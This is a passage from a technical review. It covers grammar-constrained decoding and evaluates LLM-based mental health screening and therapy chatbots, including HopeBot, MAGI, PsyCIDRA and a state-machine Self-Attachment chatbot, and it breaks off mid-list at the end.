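Newer tools can enforce a rule exactly. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how. Before the model picks its next token, a separate program checks every token in the vocabulary. It marks a token 1 if adding it to the text so far could still lead to a valid text, and 0 otherwise. This list of ones and zeros is called a mask. The software sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1, and picks from those. When a formal grammar defines the rule, the method is called grammar-constrained decoding.

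If p(t) is the probability that the model gave to token t, its new probability q(t) is:

q(t) = p(t) / α, if t is allowed

q(t) = 0, if t is blocked

Here α is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. When α is close to 1, the mask changes very little because the model would almost always have produced an allowed token anyway. When α is small, the mask forces a choice among tokens that the model gave little probability. Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), and these amounts add up over the length of the text.

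Developers can now buy this as a service. They write a schema, which lists the fields a reply must have and the values each may take, and the provider turns it into a grammar. With OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a reply can't omit a required field or contain an unlisted option. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* offers much the same. In both services, the guarantee lapses if the reply is cut off at its length limit or if the model refuses the request on safety grounds. A message about self-harm might well cause a refusal, so a screening chatbot needs a way to handle a missing score on the self-harm item, where the score matters most.

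A smaller problem is that Anthropic's service doesn't enforce minimum and maximum values, so a developer who wants a whole number from 0 to 3 has to list the four numbers or check the range afterwards. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, found that some existing tools blocked tokens they should have allowed.

### "Maybe sometimes?"

Suppose a chatbot asks how often a user has felt down over the past two weeks, and the user types "maybe sometimes?" A language model has to record the answer as A, B, C or D, which stand for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The probabilities below are invented, and the rescaled ones are rounded.

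| Answer to record | Model's own probability | Only A to D allowed | "Unclear" also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not at all (0) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| B: several days (1) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C: more than half the days (2) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| D: nearly every day (3) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Unclear | 0.70 | blocked | 0.70 |

The model gave the four permitted answers a total probability of only 0.30. The software divides each answer's probability by 0.30, so B rises from 0.15 to 0.50. If the software always takes the most probable option, it records a 1. The record is correctly formatted, but it omits the model's main conclusion, that the answer was unclear, and the 1 looks the same as one recorded for a user who wrote "several days".

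A one-point change can move someone across the cut-off of 10, but the consequences are worse on item 9. If the software picks an answer at random according to the new probabilities, it records "not at all" about one time in six, and a rule that reacts to any answer above 0 then does nothing. Doing nothing would often be wrong for people who seek help from a chatbot. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), a study of such users, 60.6% of the answers to item 9 were above 0.

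Adding "unclear" to the list of permitted answers fixes this. The mask then blocks nothing the model would otherwise write, so α is 1, and the most probable entry is "unclear" at 0.70. If the model returns "unclear", the code can show the user the four standard answers and ask them to choose one. It must not count "unclear" as a 0 in the total.

The extra option helps only if the model recognises doubt. A model that confidently classifies "maybe sometimes?" as "several days" will record a 1 even with the extra option available. How well models sort real answers into these categories is a separate question, which arises with HopeBot, a chatbot that delivers the PHQ-9.

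Another design records uncertainty in a separate field. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a system that interviews simulated patients and scores the 21 items of another questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory. Its prompt requires a score, a confidence from 0 to 1 and the evidence for each item. If the answer is ambiguous, the model gives its best estimate with a confidence of 0.2 to 0.5. If the conversation never touched on a symptom, the model gives 0 for both score and confidence. The confidence field preserves information that a score alone would lose, but a program that adds up the scores and ignores the confidence will treat symptoms that never came up as absent.

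### When a strict format makes the content worse

Researchers disagree about how much harm constrained decoding does. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the method can't make the correct answer less likely if the format permits that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. The mask keeps the correct answer and divides its probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability stays the same or rises.

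The proof doesn't cover a reply like "maybe sometimes?", because the correct entry is "unclear" and the format excludes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such cases as rare when the model is well trained and the schema well designed. But the four-answer schema looks well designed, since it copies the PHQ-9 exactly. The paper form has no "unclear" option either, but the patient filling it in resolves the doubt, whereas here the software does so without alerting anyone.

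Masking can also distort how often each valid text comes up, because it works one token at a time without accounting for how many valid texts could follow. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100, and each should come up a third of the time. With masking, the first digit is 1 half the time and the rest then has to be 00, so 100 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter each. In a similar example in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), one text comes up half the time instead of once in 17.

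This is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. The rule raised the probability of all three texts above the original one in eight, but not equally. A constrained sentence or a long record may have this problem, but a one-token score doesn't, since it takes only one step to generate. Constrained models can also get stuck in endless repetition, such as a run of spaces, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that this happens more often with smaller models.

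Tests on real tasks give mixed results. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asking for a format lowered accuracy on maths, science and logic problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Asking for LaTeX, a document format, also lowered the models' prose scores by about 5 to 16 points, even when the language model judging the text saw it without the markup. Three recent commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did far worse when a grammar enforced formats other than JSON, the usual format for exchanging data between programs.

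Nguyen and colleagues also mostly blame the prompt. In eleven open-weight models, constrained decoding generally did as well as free generation or better when the prompt and format were the same. It helped most when the rule gave information about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. Maninger and colleagues saw the same in a task where models write requests to web services. Constraints drawn from each service's specification eliminated illegal requests and, on one test set, more than doubled the share of correct ones.

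*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three models. Enforcement caused most of the harm, lowering accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and accounts for most of the effect, so this isn't strong evidence against constrained decoding in general. But the loss varies greatly between models, and a developer can measure it only by testing the intended model with and without the constraint, and again whenever the provider replaces the model.

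Part of the loss comes from making the model answer before it has worked through the problem. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer in a fixed format. It wrote 27, which is the intermediate value 2x − 1. When it could draft freely before filling in the format, it gave the correct answer, 14. On a set of school maths problems, drafting first raised a very small model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely first. But drafting adds text, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it nearly doubles the number of tokens when a second call does the formatting.

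A screening chatbot could do the same by having the model write a sentence about what the user probably meant before it records a score. It would still need an "unclear" option, because a model that correctly writes "the user is unsure" has to make up a score if it can only enter A to D. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of error "wrong answer, valid schema".

The closest evidence from health care comes from a study that imposed answer categories through the prompt, without masking. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models a description of an asthma emergency, 25 times each. In free text, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to reply with one of four letters for the level of urgency, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times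 and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. The two Claude models chose it every time.

That was a single case, and the team's larger test found the opposite. On 60 cases written as patients' messages, six models were right 84.4% of the time when forced to choose a letter and 78.7% when answering in free text. Much of that gap may come from the scoring, because two language models had to convert each free answer into a letter. In the four clearest emergencies, half of the free answers were scored as not urgent enough, though all of those answers told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no letter for same-day care between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". Many answers also depended on something the patient was supposed to check first, which a single letter can't express.

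### Use in mental health chatbots

No published trial appears to have tested token-level constraints in a deployed mental health chatbot. Medical researchers have used grammar-constrained decoding to extract data from clinical trial abstracts, as in *Grammar-constrained decoding for structured information extraction with fine-tuned generative models*, but patients never see that output. The nearest use with patients is in *Continually Self-Improving Language Models for Bariatric Surgery Question--Answering* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions about weight-loss surgery and blocks a list of speculative or unsafe words while the model is writing.

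For a chatbot like Tessa, a check on the finished reply would probably work better than a ban of this kind. If the mask removes the word "deficit", the model continues with the next most likely wording, which may still advise the user to eat fewer calories than they burn. A check that finds "deficit" in a draft can reject the whole reply. Constrained decoding is better suited to the part of a screening chatbot that the user doesn't see, where the model fills in a record for other software to act on.

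## HopeBot: delivering the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire

HopeBot is a research chatbot from University College London that takes people through the PHQ-9 in conversation, by text or voice, in English or Mandarin. OpenAI's GPT-4o talks with the user and sorts each answer into one of the questionnaire's four categories, and ordinary code adds up the score. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 132 adults in the UK and China in March and April 2025. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but developers can pair any model with scoring code in the same way.

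### Sorting answers and adding scores

HopeBot first talks with the user for up to 20 turns to build rapport, then goes through the nine items in order, and finally gives feedback. Users can answer an item in their own words. GPT-4o assigns each answer to A, B, C or D and enters the letter in a structured record. A separate program converts the letters to scores from 0 to 3 and adds them, so the model cannot make arithmetic mistakes and the same nine letters always produce the same total.

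The rest of the questionnaire depends on soft constraints. The system prompt specifies which item GPT-4o should ask next, how it should classify the answer and when it should ask for clarification. GPT-4o also delivers the items, so their wording depends on whether it follows the prompt. After the code adds up the score, GPT-4o writes the closing summary, including the severity category, although code could look up the category just as easily. Guo and colleagues saw no substantive departures from the item order or scoring, but a team reading logs can easily miss rare errors.

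When GPT-4o classified an answer as vague, such as "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot asked a follow-up question that offered the standard options. Guo and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o's letters with a clinician's reading of the same answers, so the study doesn't directly measure how well GPT-4o classifies answers.

A third of the participants (44) asked HopeBot to clarify an item or the scoring, and 41 of them found its answer helpful. The article later describes this as users indicating that their responses became more accurate, a stronger claim that the study did not test.

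IGOR, a 2021 prototype, avoided the sorting problem by giving users buttons for the four answers. It couldn't handle off-topic messages, though, and only ten university staff tested it. Marcus, a 2023 chatbot, sorted typed answers with an older language model. Only 18.1% of its users preferred it to an ordinary questionnaire, compared with 69.7% for HopeBot. A developer could combine the two approaches by showing the original item with four buttons and using the language model only to explain the question and discuss the answer.

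### Six passages on every turn

HopeBot also uses retrieval. Guo and colleagues assembled three searchable stores of text:

1. material on cognitive behavioural therapy, including a therapist's guide and 34 session transcripts, some of them from role-plays and YouTube simulations
2. two public collections of emotional-support material, one in English and one in Chinese
3. directories of helplines in the UK and China

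HopeBot's developers cut the documents into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens. An embedding model then turned each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar lists. When a user sends a message, the software converts it the same way and finds the two closest chunks in each store. It adds up to six chunks to the system prompt, which GPT-4o receives along with the whole conversation.

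The software has no relevance threshold, so it takes the two closest passages from each store even if none of them is close. It also searches with only the user's latest message. If the user answers "several days" to the item on appetite, the query doesn't mention appetite, and the prompt receives passages from the therapy, support and helpline stores that resemble the words "several days". A threshold would remove much of this irrelevant text, but if it were too strict, it could also remove the helpline when a user only hints at danger.

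The team can check every telephone number in the helpline store, but GPT-4o can still ignore a passage, misquote it or mix it with something from its training. To guarantee that the user sees the correct number, code has to display it directly.

An earlier preprint by the same team, *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), describes such a safeguard, in which certain keywords, such as references to self-harm, interrupted the session and triggered a prewritten message with crisis contacts. The 2026 article instead describes the helpline information as grounded in retrieval, which is a weaker guarantee if GPT-4o writes the message. That article does not report how often the safeguard was triggered. Keywords also suit this questionnaire poorly because its last item asks about self-harm, so even the answer "no, I'd never hurt myself" could trigger the crisis message.

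None of the listed sources is a guide to the PHQ-9. When users asked what an item meant, the retrieved passages came from therapy and support material, so GPT-4o probably relied mostly on its prompt and training. Guo and colleagues present retrieval as a way to reduce invented statements, but they tested only the complete system, so the study can't show whether the six retrieved passages helped.

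When participants disclosed intense emotions, HopeBot's safety instructions often led it to repeat that it wasn't a licensed psychologist and advise them to seek professional help. Some participants described its messages as repetitive and scripted. Others found the move from open conversation to the questionnaire abrupt or rushed. These harms are mild, but they affect people who have just started to open up.

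### Agreement with the written questionnaire

Participants first filled in the PHQ-9 online by themselves and then completed it with HopeBot in the same session. Of the 132 participants, 59 (44.7%) got the same total both times. The median difference was one point, and neither version gave systematically higher scores.

Guo and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.94), where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation is high when the disagreement between a person's two scores is small relative to the differences between people. About 95% of the differences between the two versions should fall within the limits of agreement, which were −4.24 to 4.15 points. Despite the high correlation, 37 people (28.0%) fell into different severity categories on the two versions, usually neighbouring ones.

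These results are compatible because most of the severity categories are only five points wide. A difference of one point barely affects the correlation, but it changes the category of anyone near a boundary. In the following invented example, eight of the nine answers are already settled:

| PHQ-9 item | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Little interest or pleasure | 1 |
| 2. Low mood | 2 |
| 3. Sleep | to be decided |
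| 4. Tiredness | 2 |
| 5. Appetite | 1 |
| 6. Feeling bad about oneself | 1 |
| 7. Concentration | 1 |
| 8. Slowness or restlessness | 0 |
| 9. Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 |

Suppose the scores for the other eight questions add up to 8. When asked about sleep, the user replies, "Quite a few bad nights, it comes and goes." If GPT-4o records "several days", the total is 8 + 1 = 9, which is in the mild range and a negative screen. If it records "more than half the days", the total is 8 + 2 = 10, which is in the moderate range and a positive screen. The code adds correctly in both cases, so the result depends on how GPT-4o scores the reply.

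Group figures can hide such changes. In the study, 39 people scored 10 or more on the written version and 37 did with HopeBot. Several people could have crossed the cut-off in each direction without changing these totals much, but the article doesn't report how many did.

HopeBot may not have caused all the disagreement. People don't always answer a questionnaire the same way twice, and no comparison group took the written version a second time. Participants also entered both results themselves in the preprint's survey, so some differences may be copying errors. But everyone did the written version first, and remembering their answers would have made the two scores agree more closely. A study that varied the order, left some time between the versions and had some people take the written form twice could separate these effects.

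A different score could be more accurate if HopeBot's explanation helped the person understand the question. Of 75 people who compared their two scores, 53 had more confidence in HopeBot's, often because of its guidance and examples. Others thought the prompts encouraged overthinking. The study can't show which score was more accurate because it didn't include a clinician's interview as a reference.

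The HopeBot study also included few people with serious depression. About 70% of participants scored below 10 on the written version, and only 14 scored 15 or more. Among the help-seeking users in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, only about 18% scored below 10, and the average was 15.95. In the HopeBot study, the correlation between the two versions was lower among people who scored 10 or more (0.79), partly because their scores covered a narrower range. HopeBot's scores also fell slightly below the written ones as symptoms became more severe. The difference shifts by only about one point between someone scoring 5 and someone scoring 20, but understating severity is more dangerous than overstating it.

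The participants were probably easier to screen than the general public. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and almost two-thirds used language models regularly. Guo and colleagues excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled, 32 of them because they completed less than 80% of the questionnaire. The exclusions may have removed some of those who struggled most with the process.

*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* mentions HopeBot in a discussion of whether conversational scores are equivalent to standard ones. Guo and colleagues have begun to address this question, and their results are better than those for questionnaires written by a model. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study of 200 people compared questionnaires generated by ChatGPT-4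 with the originals and found intraclass correlations of 0.80 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety. Because the two studies used different samples, this is only weak evidence that keeping the original items helps.

Session length is also a concern for routine screening. In ten internal tests, a full HopeBot session averaged 25 minutes, while the written PHQ-9 takes two or three. The extra time might be worthwhile for people who wouldn't complete a form or who need help understanding it, but the study didn't specifically recruit such people.

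### The missing result for item 9

The article reports agreement on total scores but doesn't report it for item 9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Totals can match even when the answers to item 9 differ. For example, someone might answer "several days" to item 9 and "not at all" to the appetite item in writing, then swap those answers with HopeBot. They would have disclosed such thoughts only in the written version.

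This is a realistic concern because a model can produce good totals while making mistakes on individual items. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (2026), GPT-4o read transcripts of interviews with ten simulated patients and scored them on the 21-item Hamilton depression scale. Its intraclass correlation for the total was 0.97, close to the experts' 0.99. But the experts reached perfect agreement on 11 items, and GPT-4o did so on only two.

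Newer models still make many errors on individual items. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026) tested ten models on transcripts of three simulated interviews, with 100 items to rate in each. The best two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the expert panel on 72% of the ratings and outperformed 64% of the 108 early-career clinicians who took part. The clinicians, who watched the full recordings, tended to infer symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often marked an item as "not assessable" even when the text contained enough to judge it. Marking an item "not assessable" is the safer error for a screening chatbot, provided that the software asks again.

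Guo and colleagues could fill the gap for item 9 with a table comparing participants' written answers with the letters GPT-4o recorded. But so few participants were severely depressed that the table might contain too few positive answers to estimate how often HopeBot misses one.

### MAGI: an interview that branches

Everyone who takes the PHQ-9 answers the same nine questions, so a misread answer changes the score but not the rest of the questionnaire. In a branching interview, such as the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI), a misread answer can also change which questions or sections come next. Clinicians use the MINI to check for major psychiatric disorders, usually in 15 to 30 minutes.

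Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAGI*, turned the MINI into a decision tree run by four software agents:

1. The navigation agent keeps track of the current question and follows the MINI's branches. Any sign of suicidal thoughts, for example, leads to more detailed questions about self-harm.
2. The question agent puts the current question into words. It can rephrase the question, explain a term or offer sympathy. To ask about loss of pleasure, it might ask someone who has mentioned hobbies whether they have felt less rewarding lately.
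3. The judgment agent decides whether the reply meets the criterion. If the reply is unclear, it has the question agent try again. After five unproductive turns, the participant has to choose between two options based on the MINI's wording.
4. The diagnosis agent compares the completed interview with the criteria in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, and links each conclusion to the participant's words.

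The tree fixes the order of questions, but the interview will take the wrong branch if the judgment agent, a language model, misreads an answer. The forced choice is less risky than making a model pick a category, because the participant does the choosing. But if participants don't want to discuss a subject, the interview may keep returning to it until they answer. A clinician could accept the refusal and record it.

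Other developers have put the model elsewhere in the process. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* uses keyword matching to choose the next follow-up question, so the same words always lead to the same branch, but it can't reliably interpret negation or indirect remarks. *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025) turns another diagnostic interview, the SCID-5, into a state machine, but uses it to generate artificial conversations between one model playing the doctor and another playing the patient.

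Bi and colleagues evaluated the conversation and the diagnosis separately. To test the conversation, MAGI and four simpler interviewers questioned participants played by language models, and experts rated the results from 1 to 5. The most informative comparison is with a single model that followed the MINI's tree. MAGI scored higher on completeness (3.50 against 3.37) and guiding the conversation (3.46 against 3.31), with smaller leads on relevance (3.58 against 3.52) and accuracy (3.50 against 3.48). Splitting the work between four agents therefore improved the conversation modestly at most, and real people may be harder to keep on topic than simulated participants.

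For the diagnosis, Bi and colleagues used 1,002 interviews labelled by two psychologists. They say the participants were real and the interviews were collected through university mental health services. Four models diagnosed from the transcripts, first directly and then using MAGI's structured reasoning. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with the direct method before each arrow and the structured one after it.

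| Model | Depression cases found, of 66 | False alarms for depression | Suicide-risk cases found, of 87 | False alarms for suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 → 29 | 100 → 9 | 21 → 81 | 1 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 → 36 | 110 → 12 | 26 → 66 | 8 → 2 |
| GLM-Zero | 52 → 40 | 194 → 33 | 25 → 84 | 46 → 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53 → 38 | 141 → 15 | 22 → 80 | 2 → 2 |

The structured method made the models much better at detecting suicide risk. When asked for a direct answer, all four missed more than two-thirds of the cases. Perhaps they applied a stricter definition of risk than the psychologists did, and the explicit criteria corrected it. For depression, the structured method greatly reduced false alarms but made every model miss more cases. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 62% to 44%.

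GPT-4o's sensitivity for depression fell, although Bi and colleagues interpret the rise in its F1 score from 0.396 to 0.558 as improved sensitivity. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and it rose because the gain in precision outweighed the loss in sensitivity. A service with few clinicians might accept this trade, but a screening programme meant to find people who need help probably shouldn't.

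These results also provide little evidence about how well the decision tree works as a runtime constraint. The test compared how the methods interpreted transcripts of completed interviews, and none of them had to conduct an interview.

A visible chain of reasoning can still be unsound. In the paper's example of generalised anxiety disorder, the participant's worries "occur every few days", and the diagnosis agent concludes that they meet the six-month requirement. DSM-5 requires worry on more days than not over those six months, which "every few days" doesn't establish. The record does allow a clinician to find the weak step. Bi and colleagues kept clinicians involved, reserved diagnosis for psychiatrists and arranged a second evaluation within 72 hours for participants who showed signs of depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts.

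### Interviews without a fixed tree

A more capable model might not need a tree. *DIPSY* (2026), an evaluation of psychiatric interviews by recent models, includes two examples involving generalised anxiety disorder. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked only about relevant symptoms that were still unresolved and reached the correct diagnosis in seven turns. GPT 5.4 also got the diagnosis right, but it asked about uncontrollable worry, which the patient had already described in the first turn.

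Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested free-form interviewing with people. Their system, PsyCIDRA, has one agent that conducts the interview and another that reads the transcript and suggests diagnoses for an expert to review. The interviewer keeps private notes on what it has covered and what remains unresolved. It can also consult the World Health Organization's diagnostic criteria and 60 short guides written by experts. It decides when to look something up, whereas HopeBot's software retrieves passages on every turn. One guide, on guarded replies, recommends asking shorter questions and respecting refusals, nearly the opposite of MAGI's forced choice.

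In October 2026, Mohammadi and colleagues reported results from interviews with 101 adult volunteers in Iran, conducted in Persian using GPT-5.6 Terra. PsyCIDRA interviewed 49 of them, and the same model with a simpler prompt interviewed the other 52. Two psychologists read the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them and decided whether each contained enough evidence to suggest a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's decision matched theirs in 79.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for the simpler system. The groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance, with a rough 95% confidence interval running from 3 points in favour of the simpler system to 31 in favour of PsyCIDRA.

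The psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's interviewer higher for rapport and flow but slightly lower for diagnostic inquiry (3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.68). This is some evidence that a model can get better at conversation without asking better clinical questions. The psychologists also had concerns about how PsyCIDRA handled a crisis in two of its 49 interviews. Its safety tool stops the interview, shows a fixed referral message and flags the session for human review, but only if the model detects the danger and calls the tool.

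Because the psychologists judged only the transcripts, they couldn't diagnose a problem that the interviewer had never asked about. PsyCIDRA's diagnoses could match theirs perfectly and still miss it. A tree like MAGI's partly guards against this because it requires certain questions whether or not the model would generate them. No study has compared the two systems directly. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting the model choose the order and wording while code keeps a list of required questions and prevents the interview from ending until each has an answer or a recorded refusal.

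## A Self-Attachment Technique chatbot: a state machine compared with a single prompt

A therapist usually finds out how a person feels and why before suggesting an exercise. Developers can describe this order in one long prompt and rely on the model to follow it, as Kuhlmeier and colleagues did with behavioural activation, or they can write a program that tracks the stage of the session. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a randomised trial.

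The chatbot teaches the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-help method based on the theory that early bonds with caregivers shape how people handle emotions. Users work through a series of exercises in which they imagine their adult self caring for the child they once were. Earlier chatbots for the technique used fixed rules, but this one runs on GPT-4o and talks with users in Farsi.

### States, conditions and transitions

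Formally, a state machine consists of a list of states, a set of conditions and a transition function. When a message arrives, the transition function checks the conditions and returns the next state. Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, give a formal definition for a Russian system that directs patients to medical specialists. If q is the current state, w is the user's message with the conversation so far, and δ is the transition function, then in slightly simplified form:

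δ(q, w) = q′, if w meets every condition for moving from q to q′

δ(q, w) = a default state, if no transition has all its conditions met

A condition can be anything that gives a yes or a no, including a message count, a keyword match or a question put to a language model. The Self-Attachment chatbot uses several kinds. In the stage called Emotion, for example, it asks how the user feels, and the rule for leaving is roughly this:

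next stage = Routing, if the user has sent at least two messages and the LLM judge finds them sufficient

next stage = Emotion, otherwise

The chatbot has 12 states, and these are the first six:

| Stage | What the chatbot does | What moves the conversation on |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Asks for the user's name and whether to speak formally | An LLM judge finds that the user has answered or declined |
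| Emotion | Asks how the user feels | At least two messages, then an LLM judge |
| Routing | Nothing the user sees | A language model labels the user's state positive or negative |
| Event | Asks what set off a negative feeling | At least two messages, then an LLM judge |
| Open conversation | Lets a user who needs it talk freely | At least four messages |
| Offer | Asks whether the user wants an exercise | Software sorts the reply into yes or no, using more than 40 Farsi patterns |

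If the user accepts, code filters the 27 exercises by the day of the programme and the user's level, and a language model picks one. In the remaining stages, the chatbot suggests the exercise, explains it, asks how it went, offers another and closes the session.

Suppose a user writes, "Bad. My sister hasn't called in three weeks." The judge might pass this reply, but the code keeps the conversation in the Emotion stage because the user has sent only one message. The minimum message count is meant to make users feel heard before the chatbot moves on. Here, it makes the chatbot ask about the feeling again and then, in the Event stage, ask for a trigger the user has already named.

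As with other stage controllers, the code enforces the order of the stages, but the decision to move between them depends mostly on a model's judgment. A lenient model could move someone to the next stage after two one-word replies. If the model labels "I'm fine, I suppose" as positive, the program offers an exercise without asking what happened.

None of the 12 states is designed for a crisis. A user who mentioned suicide in the Emotion stage would presumably get the label "negative", and the program would then ask about the trigger and offer an exercise. Any better response would depend on what GPT-4o wrote in its reply.

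### The trial

Elahimanesh and colleagues recruited 66 Farsi speakers by word of mouth and social media. Their average age was 27, and 94% had a university degree. The team randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots for eight days, without telling them which:

1. the state machine, with a separate software agent for each stage and a shared memory (22 people)
2. the same prompts and exercises collapsed into one system prompt (23 people)
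3. GPT-4o with no knowledge of the technique and no stages (21 people)

Afterwards the participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5. A low score is better for off-topic replies.

| Rating | State machine | Single prompt | Unguided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Memory of past conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
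| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Off-topic replies | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Ease of use | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.79 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant (p = 0.0018), and it would remain so after correcting for the seven ratings tested. This is surprising because one would expect a fixed sequence of stages to feel more mechanical. The other differences, including the unguided model's lead on empathy, could be due to chance. But a trial with groups of about 22 would often miss a moderate difference, so this one doesn't show that the three chatbots were equally trusted or equally good at staying on topic.

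The state machine may have felt more natural because it sent shorter messages, and more of them. In the chat logs, its messages averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 for the single prompt and 635 for the unguided model, and it sent about 21 per person, compared with 15 and 10. A prompt that covers one stage gives the model only one thing to ask about, so the replies are short and the user gets a turn sooner. Adding a length limit to the single prompt might have much the same effect, but the trial didn't test this.

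The two guided versions differed in more than their stages. The state machine had a long-term memory, with a new summary after every three messages, and chose exercises to suit the user, whereas the single prompt followed a fixed schedule. Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the agents from that of the memory, which the agents needed to share information.

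The trial measured neither clinical outcomes nor protocol fidelity. The lack of a fidelity measure matters more, because keeping to the protocol is the main reason to build a state machine. The team could have used its logs to count how often the single-prompt chatbot offered an exercise before asking about feelings. Users also may not have got far through the programme. A full pass on the negative route takes roughly ten chatbot messages, so 21 messages are enough for about two passes in eight days.

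### Earlier work with scripts

Older chatbots such as the first Tessa followed a set order because people had written their sentences in advance. In 2024, two groups tried to keep that order while using a language model to write the sentences.

*Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024) describes a script written in ordinary English that a therapist could edit. The script divided a session into eight sections, each with a few tasks and a rule about which section could come next. In one version of the chatbot, a single model checked whether the current section was complete, chose the next one and wrote the reply. The other version split these jobs among three model calls.

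The comparison used 50 conversations per version, with GPT-4o mini as both the therapist and the patients. The state machine followed the script's rules on what could come next 94.2% of the time, against 86.8% for the single prompt. But its first reply in a new section made sense only 87.6% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the single prompt, because the new instructions made the model lose track of what the patient had just said. In one case it asked "How are you doing today?" when the patient had already answered.

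In both versions a model chose the next section, so even the better one broke the rules about one time in seventeen. The Self-Attachment chatbot looks up the permitted moves in a table, so it would never make a move the rules forbid.

The same experiment shows that the other decision, whether a stage is complete, can be unreliable. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked each section that the system had marked as finished and agreed in only 45.5% of cases for the single model and 35.7% for the split version. Wasenmüller and colleagues read the disputed cases and found no clear failures. Most of GPT-4o's objections were minor, for example that the therapist hadn't explicitly asked for further questions. Their reading may be right, although Wasenmüller runs a company that develops a mental health chatbot. Either way, two models from the same company disagreed about most of the sections marked as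 finished.

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined how much of the script still has to be written by experts, using chatbots that encouraged physical activity. In an online experiment, 43 people compared a scripted chatbot, an unguided model and two models guided by the experts' full dialogues, one through fine-tuning and one through its prompt. The guided models did better than the other two on empathy, relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles.

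The team then cut the experts' part down to topics, key questions and optional advice. Before writing each reply, the model chose a strategy, such as asking a question or reflecting back what the user had said. In a ten-day field study with 21 people, this version needed less than 40% of the scripted content and did about as well as the fully scripted model, though a study that small could easily miss a real difference. The approach also allows less control over the conversation, because the model manages the flow as well as the wording.

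### A breakup chatbot that sees one phase at a time

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) cites the script-based design as a model for its chatbot, overit. The chatbot helps people re-examine painful beliefs about the end of a relationship, such as "I'll never find love again". A session lasts about 20 minutes and has four phases: hearing the story, exploring a belief, considering other interpretations, and closing.

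For every message from the user, the software calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice. One call writes the reply. Its prompt contains some general instructions, the user's answers to an initial questionnaire, the conversation so far, and the instructions for the current phase only. The other call reads the last three exchanges and checks five milestones:

1. the user has stated a core limiting belief
2. the conversation has challenged that belief
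3. the user has genuinely considered another interpretation
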